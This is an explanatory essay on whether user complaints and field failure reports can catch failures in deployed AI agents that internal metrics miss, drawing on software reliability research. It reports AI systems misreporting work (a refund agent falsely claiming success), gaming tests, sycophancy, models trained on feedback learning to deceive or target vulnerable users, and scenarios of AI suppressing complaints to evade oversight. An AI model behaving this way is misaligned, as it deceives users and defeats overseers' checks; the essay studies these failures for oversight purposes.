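# User complaints and field failure reports as an independent check on deployed AI agents

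## Field reports, internal metrics and the argument for comparing them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Companies use agents for work such as writing software and answering customers. The developer who builds an agent and the operator who deploys it are often different companies. Both judge it mainly by internal metrics, which are figures they produce themselves, such as test scores and success rates. Field signals are evidence from the agent's actual use, such as support tickets, crash records, angry posts and letters from people it has harmed. Operating system makers and vaccine regulators have collected similar evidence for decades. Whether field signals can catch failures that don't show up in internal metrics depends on several conditions, and people who say "we would have heard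 about it" usually assume that all of them hold.

### A dashboard at 98%

Suppose a shop puts a customer-service agent on its website and lets it issue refunds. In one month the agent handles 10,000 conversations, and the dashboard shows 98% of them as resolved. In the same month, many customers email the shop because their refunds never arrived.

Field reports and internal metrics can disagree without either being false, and much depends on how "resolved" is defined. The software company Intercom publishes definitions for its customer-service agent, Fin, in *Reporting metrics & attributes*. A resolution is "confirmed" when the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" when the customer leaves without asking for a human or replying negatively. The resolution rate is the total of confirmed and assumed resolutions as a share of the conversations in which Fin had a chance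 to resolve the matter. It therefore excludes customers who demand a person before asking anything else, and counts those who give up in silence as successes.

Suppose a customer asks the shop for £40 back. The agent sends the request to the payment system, the request times out, and the agent replies that the refund is on its way. The customer says thanks, which makes this a confirmed resolution, the better of the two kinds. Ten days later the money has not arrived. Fin also offers a recontact rate, but it only counts customers who start a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution, so it would miss a customer who returned after ten days. The customer may not come back to the chat at all. On Intercom's user forum, evidueMaker (2026), who was thinking of building a product to track such cases, pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*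 that customers who email or phone instead do not appear in the chat figures. Another participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited the resolutions and typically found only a handful of false ones, mostly where the customer had ignored good advice. The chat figures can therefore miss failures, but the thread gives no reason to think they usually miss many.

Complaints alone do not show that the 98% is wrong, either, because an accurate 98% still leaves 200 unresolved conversations a month. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses pass^k for the probability that an agent succeeds at all of k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 98% of the time, pass^20 is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so about a third of customers who use the agent twenty times will have at least one failure. Complaints count against the metric only if there are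 more of them than a 98% success rate would explain, or if they concern something the metric scored as a success, as the missing refunds do.

### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, where "service" means the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years before it produces an error, and many errors never cause a failure.

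In the shop, the fault is software that treats a timeout as a success. It stayed dormant while the payment system responded quickly. On the first slow day it produced an error, a record marked "refunded" when no refund had been made. The failure came when the agent told the customer that the refund had gone through. The customer found out ten days later that it hadn't.

Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification described the job badly. An operator therefore cannot dismiss a complaint by showing that the agent followed its instructions.

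An agent's mistake may have no visible effect until long after it happens. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent that misunderstands an instruction at its first step and carries on, with nothing visibly wrong until much later. A conventional program often stops with an error message where it breaks. An agent can instead produce a silent failure, which gives no error message and looks like success to the user or the monitoring, as the false refund did for ten days.

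People outside the organisation see at most the failures, while people inside can in principle also see errors before they do harm. Most field signals therefore appear later than the first signs in a good log, and they are useful only to the extent that the log, or whoever reads it, misses something.

### Internal metrics and four ways they mislead

The earliest internal metrics come from evaluations before release. The developer gives the agent a task with fixed criteria for success, usually several times because the agent's behaviour varies between runs, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be ordinary code, such as a set of software tests, another AI model using a written rubric, or a person. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. If an agent writes that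 it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A grader that read only the shop agent's replies would accept its false claim to have issued a refund.

Other measures need live users. In an A/B test, the developer gives one group of users the new version and another group the old one, then compares their behavior, such as whether they finish their task or come back. The test takes days or weeks. Automated graders can score samples of real conversations. Logs record the agent's trajectory, which is its sequence of reasoning steps, actions and results. Huo and colleagues argue that many failures are visible only in the trajectory.

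The resolution rate is based on what customers do, but it is still an internal metric because the vendor chose to count a customer's silence as success. Similarly, a single thumbs-down is a field signal, but it becomes part of an internal metric when the vendor averages thousands of ratings into a satisfaction score.

Any of these figures can read well while the agent fails, and there are four ways for that to happen:

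- A blind metric does not measure the thing that went wrong, as a resolution rate takes no account of whether any money moved.
- A gamed metric rises because training, or the agent itself, has found a way to score without doing the job, as when Claude gained an unfair advantage in some of Anthropic's internal tests by reading the history of earlier attempts.
- Tampering alters the means of measurement, so that somebody, possibly the agent, has changed the logs, the tests or the grader.
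- Misreporting leaves the measurement sound, but the organisation passes on a different figure, or only the flattering ones.

The term "compromised metric" covers the last three. The distinction between them matters because outside evidence exposes some more easily than others. When a metric is merely blind to a failure, nobody is trying to hide it, and one clear ticket may be enough to establish it. An organisation that misreports its success rate probably also runs the complaints desk, so it could misreport those too. An agent that learned in training to please graders may also have learned to please customers, in which case fewer of them will complain.

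### What counts as a field signal

| Field signal | Who produces it | Does a person have to decide to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | A user, or staff writing one up for a user | Yes |
| Thumbs rating | A user | Yes, though it takes one click |
| Crash telemetry | The software, automatically | Not each time; a user or administrator can allow or block it in advance |
| Public post | A user or anyone else | Yes |
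| Incident report | The operator, the developer or a member of the public | Yes, though the law may require it |
| Complaint from an affected third party | A person or organisation that the agent harmed without being its user | Yes, and the complainant must first work out whom to write to |

Crash telemetry differs from other field reports because the software itself sends the record to its maker when it stops or makes an error. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes Microsoft's system for Windows, which collects reports of crashes, hangs and failed installations from about a billion computers. The user only has to answer yes or no, with "no" as the default, and can make either answer permanent.

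Anthropic's *Data usage* lists what Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on the programmer's own machine, sends back. It sends performance figures and error logs automatically unless the user turns them off, but the error logs are off by default for customers who reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Whether Anthropic sees a fault could therefore depend on which customer it affects. Reports that users choose to send tend to carry more detail when they take more effort. A pop-up survey records only a rating, and a second, optional question asks whether Anthropic may see the transcript. The feedback command sends the whole conversation, including code, and can also open a public entry on GitHub, where programmers share code and report defects.

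Software can send an automatic report only if it detects that something went wrong. These reports describe the program's internal state at that moment, according to *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, while reports from people describe outward symptoms. The shop's agent never crashed, so it would have sent no report, and only someone looking at a bank statement could see the symptom.

Public posts and third-party complaints allow more people to report failures. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use the term "affected population" for a group that may include a user's family, the patients of a doctor who uses the system, or people whose loan applications it decides. Many of these people have no account with the operator and no access to a feedback button.

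An incident report is more formal. The definition most governments have available comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces it. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is an AI hazard. Perset and colleagues intend their framework for both mandatory and voluntary reports, and want anyone to be able to file one. A missing £40 might qualify as harm to property, but it seems unlikely that anyone would report it this way.

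### The argument in six premises

The case for using field signals as a check runs like this. An agent is failing and its internal metric reads well. Then:

1. Whatever misled the metric did not also mislead the field signal.
2. Someone outside the organisation can notice the failure.
3. Someone who notices it reports it.
4. The report stands out from ordinary complaints.
5. It arrives in time to limit the damage.
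6. Somebody with power over the agent believes the report and traces the harm to the agent.

If all six conditions hold, field reports reveal problems that the internal metric did not show, early enough to be useful. The example of the shop's refunds shows how each condition can fail.

Suppose the shop directs complaints to the same chat window. The customer writes that the money has not come, the agent apologises and repeats that it is on its way, the customer leaves, and the complaint is recorded as resolved. Both checks fail from one cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Training can create a similar link. The ChatGPT update described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) had been trained with thumbs ratings as a reward signal, so users' approval partly reflected what the model had learned to do to win it. Anthropic compares the methods of checking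 an agent to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. The first premise is that the holes do not line up, and one can measure how far they do.

The second premise fails for a customer who never checks the bank statement, and the third fails for one who notices that £8 is missing but doesn't bother to report it. But the premises don't have to hold for every customer, because one careful person who writes in is enough, even if a thousand others stay silent.

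One careful user's report is rarely enough to establish that an agent has a fault. If a shop already gets thirty emails a week about late refunds because banks are slow, the first report of a real fault looks just like the others. Dai and colleagues point out that one bad experience does not necessarily imply a fault in the system, while a growing number of similar ones may. A single report can still stand out if it includes proof, such as a transcript alongside a bank statement, but most don't.

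The refund customers' complaints also arrive late. A reasonable person waits ten days before complaining, and an agent that makes ten false promises a day will have made about a hundred by then. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. The shop can still pay a February refund in March, but a company may never recover a database that an agent deleted.

The last premise can fail when staff check a complaint against a record containing the same error that caused it. They see "refunded" and advise the customer to ring the bank. Even if the shop accepts that the money is missing, it may blame the payment company. Attribution means tracing a harm to the agent, the version and the fault that caused it. Huo and colleagues advise operators to match every user report with the agent's trajectory for that task, and warn that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

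The premises are links in a chain, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If p₁ is the probability that the first premise holds, p₂ the probability that the second holds given the first, and so on, then the probability that the whole check works is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

If each of the six links has a value of 0.9, P is 0.53, and if each is 0.8, P is 0.26. If any link is zero, P is zero, no matter how many customers would complain about other failures. The values also apply to a particular failure rather than to the agent as a whole. With the same agent, a missing refund may pass all six links while a subtly wrong summary fails at the second.

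When the chain breaks, someone may still discover the failure another way, for example if an engineer happens to read the right transcript, but field reports will not have revealed it in time. In most cases the organisation will have heard nothing unusual, just as it would if the agent were working.

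## When field reports are independent of internal metrics

Two checks on an agent are independent if a miss by one gives no information about whether the other will miss too. In symbols:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses)

If evaluations miss 22% of failures, field reports miss 27%, and these misses are independent, about 5.9% of failures escape both checks. The true figure is usually higher because some failures are hard for either check to detect. This is so even when the checks share no staff, code or data and nobody has tampered with either.

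### Failures that are hard for every check

Suppose that 80% of an agent's failures are plain, such as a reply in the wrong language, and 20% are hidden, such as a contract summary that leaves out one clause. Evaluations miss 5% of the plain failures and 90% of the hidden ones. Field reports miss 10% and 95%. Within each group the two checks really are independent. Out of 1,000 failures, the misses come out like this:

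| | Plain | Hidden | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Evaluations miss | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Field reports miss | 80 | 190 | 270 |
| Both miss | 4 | 171 | 175 |

The evaluations and field reports both miss 17.5% of failures, about three times the 5.9% expected if their misses were independent. The misses overlap because 180 of the 220 failures that the evaluations miss are hidden, and users tend not to report hidden failures. Field reports catch 73% of all failures but only 45 of those 220, or 20%, which is the relevant figure for a company hoping that complaints will make up for bad metrics.

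This reasoning comes from safety-critical software, where several teams sometimes write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides each output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how such versions tend to fail together. In their model, each input has a difficulty, roughly the probability that a programmer handled it wrongly. For example, landing an aircraft in wind shear is harder to program for than level flight on a calm day. Even if two versions fail independently on any given input, they fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, because a failure by one suggests that the input was hard.

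Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that an input could be hard for one team and easy for the other. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then applied the idea to two ways of finding faults in a single program, which is close to the case of evaluations and complaints. Their result amounts to adding a term to the product:

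P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the failures that are hard for one check to catch also tend to be hard for the other. With two groups of failures, it equals the product of the two groups' shares and each check's gap in miss rate between the groups. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.1156, and adding it to 0.0594 gives the 17.5%.

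The covariance can also be negative. If the evaluations stay the same, but field reports miss 33% of the failures that are easy for evaluations to catch and only 3% of the hard ones, field reports still miss 27% overall. Only 1.9% of failures then escape both checks, fewer than if the two checks were independent. Littlewood and colleagues think that engineers who prefer a mix of methods are hoping for something like this.

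Field reports therefore have no special value merely because they come from outside. If the company in the table had ignored its users and written a second evaluation suite with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first, 16.4% of failures would have escaped both suites, slightly fewer than escape both the evaluations and the field reports. Complaints are more useful than a second suite only if users are good at noticing the failures that evaluations tend to miss. A missing £40 may be such a failure, but an omitted contract clause probably isn't.

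An operator can estimate the covariance between evaluation misses and field-report misses from a set of failures found by a third method, such as a random audit of transcripts against bank records. If the audit finds 200 failures, of which the evaluations missed 44, field reports missed 54, and both missed 35, the overlap of 35 is well above the roughly 12 expected if the misses were independent. The estimate will still make the two checks look more independent than they are if the auditors tend to miss the same failures.

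Two checks can also influence each other directly, and the formula leaves this out. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures* that most models of this type make very restrictive assumptions and fit cases where the teams work in rigorous isolation. But AI developers read their users' complaints, write evaluations based on them and train on users' ratings, any of which can lead to a common-cause failure.

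### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

Engineers once hoped that programs would fail independently if separate teams wrote them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this by having 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. All the students worked from one specification. The experimenters had revised the specification after an earlier study exposed its ambiguities, and they told the students not to discuss the project with each other.

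Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million cases.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. At those failure rates, if the programs failed independently, two or more would fail together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

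Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults crossed between the universities, so the students' location didn't explain them. The programmers had independently misunderstood the same parts of the mathematics. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not on a machine with limited precision. More than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot 180 degrees.

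Knight and Leveson offered two explanations for shared failures that also bear on agents. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, or testing may remove individual slips and leave common misconceptions. Evaluations before release would have the same effect on an agent. In the worked example, hidden failures are 20% of all failures but 82% of those missed by the evaluations, so most of the failures that are easy to catch are gone before users encounter the agent.

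The experiment covered one small problem. The programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result applied to other software. Some supporters of the multi-version method attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still found clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

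NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They considered the other arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. Today's agents fail far more often, so their operators at least have enough failures to count when checking for independence.

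### What each field signal shares with the metrics

For a given failure, how independent a field signal is depends mostly on who or what produces it, what any human reporter has seen, and whether the developer trains on the signal. The table starts with the signals that have most in common with internal metrics.

| Field signal | What it shares with internal metrics | Example of a failure that defeats both |
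|---|---|---|
| Telemetry that the agent's own software writes | The same code and records | The software treats a timeout as a completed refund |
| Ratings that the developer uses as a training reward | Whatever training has learned to push up | A reply pleases the user and misleads them |
| Unsolicited complaints | The user's belief in the agent's account of its work | The customer accepts a false explanation |
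| Reports by strangers | Little, until the operator checks them against its own records | An error harms someone who cannot see the cause |

The ranking of reports by independence can vary. A crash record from the operating system, like those Microsoft collects from Windows, doesn't rely on the crashed program's own reporting, and may be more independent than a customer's complaint. A thumbs-down is also better evidence at a company that has never used such ratings for training.

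Ratings can lose their independence even when they aren't used as a reward, if the developer builds a metric to predict them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in real reactions. Han and colleagues suggest using the score, alongside checks on safety and factual accuracy, to decide which versions to release. That seems sensible, but the better the metric predicts the reactions, the less the reactions can reveal that the metric missed.

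A stranger's report has the opposite strengths. A supplier who receives an unintended order has not read the agent's reassuring messages, and nobody trained the agent on that supplier's approval. But an independent signal can still be nearly useless. A signal that catches a random 1% of failures satisfies the formula, yet it misses 99% of the failures that the evaluations missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

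OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, lets readers compare several checks on the same fault. GPT-4o was more a chat model than an agent, but developers can also train agents on users' ratings.

OpenAI trains such a model by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model towards the responses that score well. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including the new reward signal based on thumbs ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

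Before release, the update went through offline evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers and an A/B test on a small number of users. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. The expert testers did not flag sycophancy by name, but some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

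OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' unease should delay an update with good metrics. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the next two days OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

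The checks failed for different reasons. None of the offline evaluations that counted towards release tested for sycophancy. The A/B test measured, among other things, thumbs ratings and which response users preferred, but training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. To that extent, the test showed only that training had worked, a problem that testing on more users would not have solved.

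OpenAI doesn't explain why wider use exposed what the ratings had missed, beyond noting that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. There are a few likely reasons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records a user's immediate reaction to one reply, and a flattering reply feels fine at the time. Users notice the problem only when they see a pattern, either because the model has called ten of their ideas in a row brilliant or because they read a conversation in which it treated someone else the same way. They can describe that pattern in a written complaint, whereas a thumbs-down doesn't record a reason. Averaging can also hide the problem. If a thousand users enjoy the praise and five find it alarming, the satisfaction score goes up, but the five may write in. A release to everyone would reach many more such people than a small A/B test would.

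So the first premise failed for ratings but held for something in the wider evidence. It is unclear how much complaints contributed, because OpenAI lists usage, internal signals and feedback together without saying which was decisive. Although the expert testers worked with OpenAI and the raters were members of the public, the testers' judgement was more independent because nobody had trained the model to please them.

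OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy evaluations. It also planned an early test phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give direct feedback. Some of the evidence that users put into words would then arrive before a release instead of after it.

### Models trained on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more extreme version of this fault in simulation the year before. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they took small, safety-trained language models and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from other language models playing the users.

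One of their four settings closely resembles the shop's refunds. The user asks the model to book a flight or something similar, the booking tool returns an error, and the user cannot see what the tool did. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Over repeated training rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip, or to continue without mentioning the error. Both the rating and the transcript then looked better. A passenger turned away at the airport would have complained, but the users rated the model before that could happen.

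In a second setting, simulated users asked for support with problems such as drug use. When only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal the problem, since 98% of users have nothing to complain about and the other 2% are pleased.

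The obvious fixes did not work well. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but made the model look safer on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to keep harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. Users are much less likely to complain about being talked out of a trip than about a ticket that doesn't exist.

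The study's weakness is that its users were simulated and gave ratings as the experimenters had instructed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users, but argue that the 2% result makes this matter less, because a small minority of users who reward bad behaviour would be enough to produce the effect.

In a later study with real users, Han and colleagues at Meta trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts from users. Hearts are rare, at about 0.1% of messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version received 28% more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further in the aggressive version. Optimizing too hard for hearts produced a model that kept signing off with "Bye!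 Sending Love!", because people often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. The predictor also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward them.

A later Meta project found similar problems with thumbs ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to save their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than rate a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict thumbs ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave thumbs ratings when saying goodbye, when flattery is common. Nie and colleagues concluded that such signals were unsuitable as a direct training reward, and used them only to help rank candidate responses for the training data.

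Their twelfth version failed in a week-long A/B test: one of the two measures of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%, and the other barely moved. A reward model, a program that predicts which response people will prefer, had rated it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on real users' conversations, compared with the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, rated it above its predecessor only 43.7% of the time.

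Meta's A/B test caught the problem, whereas OpenAI's had not. Training at Meta had exploited errors in a prediction of what people would like, so testing the model on real people was enough to reveal the problem. OpenAI had apparently trained a model that people really did like, at least reply by reply, so a test of whether they liked it could not reveal the problem. Meta's test would also have missed a version that kept people chatting in ways that were bad for them. The gap between the two reward models was a separate warning that was easy to check. Nie and colleagues now treat such a gap as a red flag, along with any win rate above 65%.

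### Whether complaints would go the same way

GPT-4o's fault came to light because training had not yet optimised for every signal. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that powerful optimisation would eventually corrupt the remaining signals. He starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. For example, people want to prevent crime but can measure reported crime. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue the measurable goal by trial and error. In one of his examples, law enforcement drives complaints down, in the long run by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. People notice and correct the measures for a while, but the system later becomes too complicated for human reasoning to correct.

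Even if complaints about concealed failures usually arrive eventually, training on them could teach AI systems to avoid detection rather than failure. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes this in fiction. People can no longer follow what their AI systems are doing, so they judge them by results. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. Whenever someone discovers such a fraud, developers penalise it heavily in training and add more sensors and audits. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as fraud, which for a long time is almost as good as avoiding fraud. But machines come to build and maintain the sensors too, and the whole system ends up "designed to make sure that there are never any reports of trouble", so no report shows when it finally breaks down.

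For the refund agent, this would begin in an ordinary way, with the shop counting every complaint about a missing refund in the following month as a penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by issuing refunds properly or by persuading customers that they aren't owed one. Either would stop the false promises. The switch from lying to steering in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment was a small case of the second outcome, although the pressure there came from a filter rather than late complaints.

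The problem may get worse as models become more capable. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user already believes. An agent that could also work out which customers never check their statements could easily keep complaints down.

Christiano did not present the 2021 story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society copes better, and the outcome is still worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. In the discussion of the 2019 post, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument seemed to assume that human reasoning stays as weak as it is now, when people could use AI to improve it. Carl Shulman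 thought the halfway state was unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo the damage.

A reader of the 2021 story asked why some inspecting AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the deception. Christiano answered that it would if it could explain the problem so that people understood it, and that the story depends on plans that look harmless to people even after somebody has pointed out all the catches. He said this was one way the story was more pessimistic than his default view. It is also where the story differs most from present-day agents, because a customer needs no help to understand that £40 has not arrived.

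For now, the independence of complaints depends largely on whether developers train on them. Williams, Han and Nie and their colleagues all worked with ratings, reactions or other signals from within the conversation. None of them trained a model to reduce unsolicited complaints, so the claim that such training would corrupt complaints is still an extrapolation. A company could unintentionally apply some pressure by keeping the versions of its agent that draw the fewest complaints, but it would make only a handful of these choices a year, while Han and colleagues' training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. A developer that wants complaints to remain a useful check therefore has a reason to keep at least one complaint channel out of training, as it would a set of test questions, and to accept a somewhat less pleasing agent as a result.

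Keeping complaints out of training does not fully protect their independence, because ordinary repairs also change which failures are left. Suppose each of the 1,000 failures in the worked example comes from a separate fault, and the company fixes every fault that either check caught. After it fixes those 825 faults, the evaluations pass and the complaints stop, but 175 faults remain, and 171 of them are hidden.

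## What software reliability engineering learned from field failures

Software engineers relied on field failures long before there were AI agents, mainly because tests differed from real use, not because metrics were gamed. A test suite contains the uses a tester thought of, in proportions the tester chose, and a program that does well on that mix can do badly on the mix of uses it gets in the field.

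### The operational profile

John Musa, who worked on software reliability at Bell Laboratories, used the term "operational profile" for the ways a system is used in practice and how often each occurs. Without a profile, a program has no single failure rate. Suppose the shop's agent handles three kinds of request and fails at each with a fixed probability.

| Request | Failure rate | Share of tests | Share of real requests in January |
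|---|---|---|---|
| Track an order | 0.1% | 60% | 50% |
| Refund to a card | 0.5% | 39% | 40% |
| Refund split between a card and a gift voucher | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| All requests | | 0.46% fail | 2.25% fail |

The bottom row is the sum of each failure rate multiplied by that request's share. The same agent fails about five times as often in January as in the tests because people are returning Christmas presents. If the tester had forgotten about vouchers and tracked a few more card refunds instead, the test figure would have been 0.26%, even though every test result would still have been correct.

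One remedy is to test according to the expected usage profile. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, recommended drawing test cases at random from all possible uses, in proportion to how often users are expected to need them. They contrasted this with coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through the code and is as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one. But testers must estimate the profile in advance, which is hard for an agent that accepts anything a customer can type, whereas real traffic has the right proportions by definition.

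Field failure reports, however, reflect only how the users who produced them used the software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for a different one. The mix of uses also changes over time. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the events that turned its faults into failures changed over the period. A year with few complaints from British customers is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will perform in its first week of handling returns in Germany.

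### What a clean test run can show

Suppose the shop solves the profile problem by drawing 1,000 test tasks at random from real requests, and the agent passes them all. Its failure rate could still be well above zero. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, Butler and Finelli give the probability of at least one failure in n tasks as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a clean run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

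(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 clean tasks, the bound is 0.3%. If customers use the agent 100,000 times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the test was too small to rule out 300. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take 300,000 clean tasks. Few developers could afford to run and grade that many, but customers run that many in three days.

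When software appears to run without failure in the field, usually all that is known is that nobody complained. If only one failure in a hundred leads to a complaint, three days without complaints would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 100 a day, rather than the one a day that would apply if every failure were reported.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the same problem by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer should put the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of getting through another period as long as the test. Engineers can also count runs or transactions instead of hours, as *Software Reliability Theory* notes, which suits agents better. By this formula, the shop's agent has an even chance of failing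 within its first 1,000 live tasks, or about a quarter of an hour, and about a 1% chance of getting through the first day without a failure.

A developer whose earlier agents worked doesn't start from complete ignorance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini reasoned that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no view of how often it succeeds, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes in a row, the probability is 10/11, or 91%. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

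For systems such as aircraft controls, the target can be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system fails once in ten billion hours on average, testing ten copies until the first failure would take about 114,000 years. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to demonstrate very high dependability soundly before a system went into operation. A shop's refund agent can be far less reliable than that and still be worth having. For failures that customers notice and report, a few days of use can provide more evidence than any test the shop could pay for.

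### Adams's study of nine IBM products

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known study of how field failures relate to the faults behind them. Cobb and Mills, who reproduce the data, report that Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each to its origin. The products included an operating system, a database system and a compiler. The data table groups the faults by how long an average user would have to run the software before encountering a given fault.

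| Average time for one user to meet the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

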